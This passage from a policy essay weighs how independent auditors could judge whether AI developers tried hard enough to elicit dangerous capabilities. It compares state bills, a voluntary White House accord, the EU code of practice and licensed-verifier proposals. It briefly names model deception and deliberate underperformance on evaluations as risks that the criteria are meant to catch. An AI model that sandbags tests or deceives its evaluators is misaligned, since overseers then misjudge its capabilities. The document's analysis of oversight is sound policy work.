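- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
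- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

This closely resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley audit of internal controls, except that financial auditors judge the controls against a recognised framework. Under the Accord, "as intended" apparently means as the company intended, so a harness that stops every run after thirty steps would work as intended if the company chose that limit. The Accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish, though it suggests that lawmakers may eventually turn the steps into law.

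| | Legal force | What the auditor judges | Rule on how hard to try to elicit capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Binding; audits from 2028 | Whether the developer substantially complied with the section on frameworks | None; the developer describes its own approach |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Whether an AI system complies with state law | Depends on the law or standard behind the audit |
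| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nothing directly; it regulates the auditors | None expected from a registry |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whether the company's controls work as intended | None |

Illinois will let developers satisfy the act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict and requires independent audits. The Accord would probably not qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

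Virginia has chosen to study the question first. Brown notes that its legislature asked a state commission to report by November 1, 2026 on whether independent verification is feasible, and to consider whether anyone has identified measurable indicators of risk. This order is sensible because a state that finds no such indicators can still avoid requiring audits that depend on them.

### Elicitation in the EU's code of practice

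The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, deals with elicitation much more directly. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, for example by adjusting computing budgets, tools and prompts or by training the model further. At a minimum, they should match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and the conditions in which customers are expected to use it.

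The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Under the IAASB's five tests, this wording is clearly relevant because it ties the amount of effort to what an attacker could do. It is also more complete than any of the American texts because it covers weak testing and deliberate underperformance. People who work in the field can understand it.

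The code's main weakness is reliability. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a simple harness was state of the art in a given month, and about how skilled the relevant attackers are. The developer also judges both questions first. This weakens neutrality, because a developer that assumes less skilled attackers has less work to do and a better chance of a low score. An accountant could use the code as a starting point but would have to add detail before giving an opinion.

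### Three possible criteria for adequate elicitation

The following criteria are invented, and each could apply to the test of fifty network-intrusion exercises. They run from vague to checkable.

A best-efforts rule could read, "The developer shall make reasonable efforts to find the model's full capabilities." This rule would never go out of date and would cover any method, but it would be almost useless to an auditor. The developer could defend the 6% score by pointing to a week of work, and the auditor could object only with a personal opinion.

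**Matching an attacker.** *The developer shall try every method that three specialists with $100,000 of computing could realistically use within six months of release, and give evidence for leaving any out.* The developer must then list its methods and defend any gaps, which gives the auditor something to check. The list would grow as new techniques appeared, without a change to the rule. However, the auditor needs enough skill to notice a missing method, and has to predict what attackers will learn in the six months after release.

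Whoever sets the standard could measure how reliable this criterion is by asking three assessors to separately list the methods that such a team would use. If each named ten methods and all three agreed on eight, an opinion based on the criterion would mean roughly the same thing no matter which assessor gave it. If they agreed on only two, the description of the attacker would need more detail.

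**A fixed checklist.** *The developer shall:*

- *train a copy of the model to stop refusing, and confirm that it refuses none of the fifty exercises;*
- *test it with three different harnesses, including one built by outsiders;*
- *train it on ten worked solutions to similar exercises;*
- *keep doubling the computing budget until a doubling adds no more than one completed exercise.*

An auditor could check all of this in a few days, and two auditors would nearly always agree. A developer could also budget for the work in advance. But even the precise-looking rule on computing can mislead. Suppose the model completes three exercises, and a doubled budget would let it repeat those and give it a 6% chance on each of the other 47. On average, the doubling would raise the score by nearly six percentage points. The chance that it adds no more than one exercise in a single trial is

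0.94⁴⁷ + 47 × 0.06 × 0.94⁴⁶ ≈ 0.22

so the developer would be allowed to stop too early about 22% of the time. Repeating the trial several times would reduce the error, at a higher cost.

| | Best efforts | Matching an attacker | Fixed checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | In principle | Yes, if the attacker is realistic | Only while the listed methods are the best ones |
| Complete | Covers everything and specifies nothing | Covers all the methods the attacker might use | Omits anything not on the list |
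| Reliable | No | Partly; assessors may picture different abilities | Yes |
| Neutral | Favours the developer, which decides what is reasonable | Depends on who describes the attacker | Depends on who writes the list |
| Understandable | Easy to read, hard to interpret | Yes, for specialists | Yes |

The checklist would go out of date quickly. An inadequate hacking test would have met a list that required only UK AISI's original budget of 10 million tokens. A list written before OpenAI found the two settings that tripled a model's puzzle scores might not have included either setting. If the list is revised once a year and a developer releases a new model every three months, each version will apply to up to four of that developer's models. Developers may also treat the list as the most they need to do.

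A standard could combine the two more specific criteria, using the checklist as a minimum and the attacker criterion as the actual requirement. The checklist could expire after six months unless its authors renewed it. It could also require developers to try any published method that had beaten a developer's score by at least five percentage points in the past year. This clause would cover new methods without being rewritten, and an auditor could check compliance from public records. It would still miss techniques that attackers or rival companies kept secret.

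The auditor would have to word the opinion carefully, because the IAASB considers specially written criteria unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its users. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the developer completed the checklist, and perhaps limited assurance that it matched the attacker. Neither opinion would justify claiming that the model cannot carry out intrusions.

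### Freedman and Scholl on licensed verifiers

If governments can't write good criteria quickly enough, they could leave more of the work to specialist firms. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, proposes that governments set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

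Under this model, developers choose whether to take part, and those certified by a licensed firm get some protection from legal liability. A firm that fails to uphold the government's standards can lose its licence. In an article for the news site Transformer, Freedman argued that independent verification would keep technical facts separate from political choices. Competition is also supposed to push the firms to develop better tests. The model is attractive for elicitation because a private specialist can adopt a new harness much faster than a legislature can.

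In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies that competing verifiers would do the minimum the government required and then compete on speed and cost. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more lenient agency if the first one refused the top rating. Those agencies also had government approval, but a strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened the lenient agencies' survival.

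Scholl thinks the incentives could be worse in AI. People who buy a building usually want strong fire codes, because they don't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since much of the harm from an accident or attack would fall on other people.

A developer choosing a verifier would probably care more about speed than the fee. Suppose, for example, that one verifier charges $300,000 and takes three weeks, while a more thorough rival charges $600,000 and takes eight. If a new model earns $10 million a week, choosing the thorough firm adds $300,000 in fees and delays $50 million in sales. Paying verifiers from a common pool would remove the difference in fees but not the much larger cost of delay. The government could address that cost by setting a minimum testing period for every model, so that no verifier could win clients by finishing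 early.

Random assignment would also stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, as it did for the plants in Gujarat. Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. It would if every verifier got an equal share of the work regardless of quality. A regulator could instead have second teams recheck some results, and give more assignments to the verifiers whose scores the second teams rarely beat. Verifiers would then compete to find hidden capabilities, and developers would still not choose among them.

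Freedman's outcome-based standards work only if someone can observe the outcome. "No catastrophic cyberattack" is a poor test of a verifier, since years might pass without an attack even if the verifier's work were bad. The regulator could check "No outside team later raises the score above the safety threshold" much sooner, sometimes within months of a model's release. That would be too late to prevent the release, but the regulator could suspend a careless verifier before it certified many more models. Without a rule like this, Scholl's comparison with the rating agencies is persuasive, because a verifier could lose business for being strict long before it lost its licence for being lenient.
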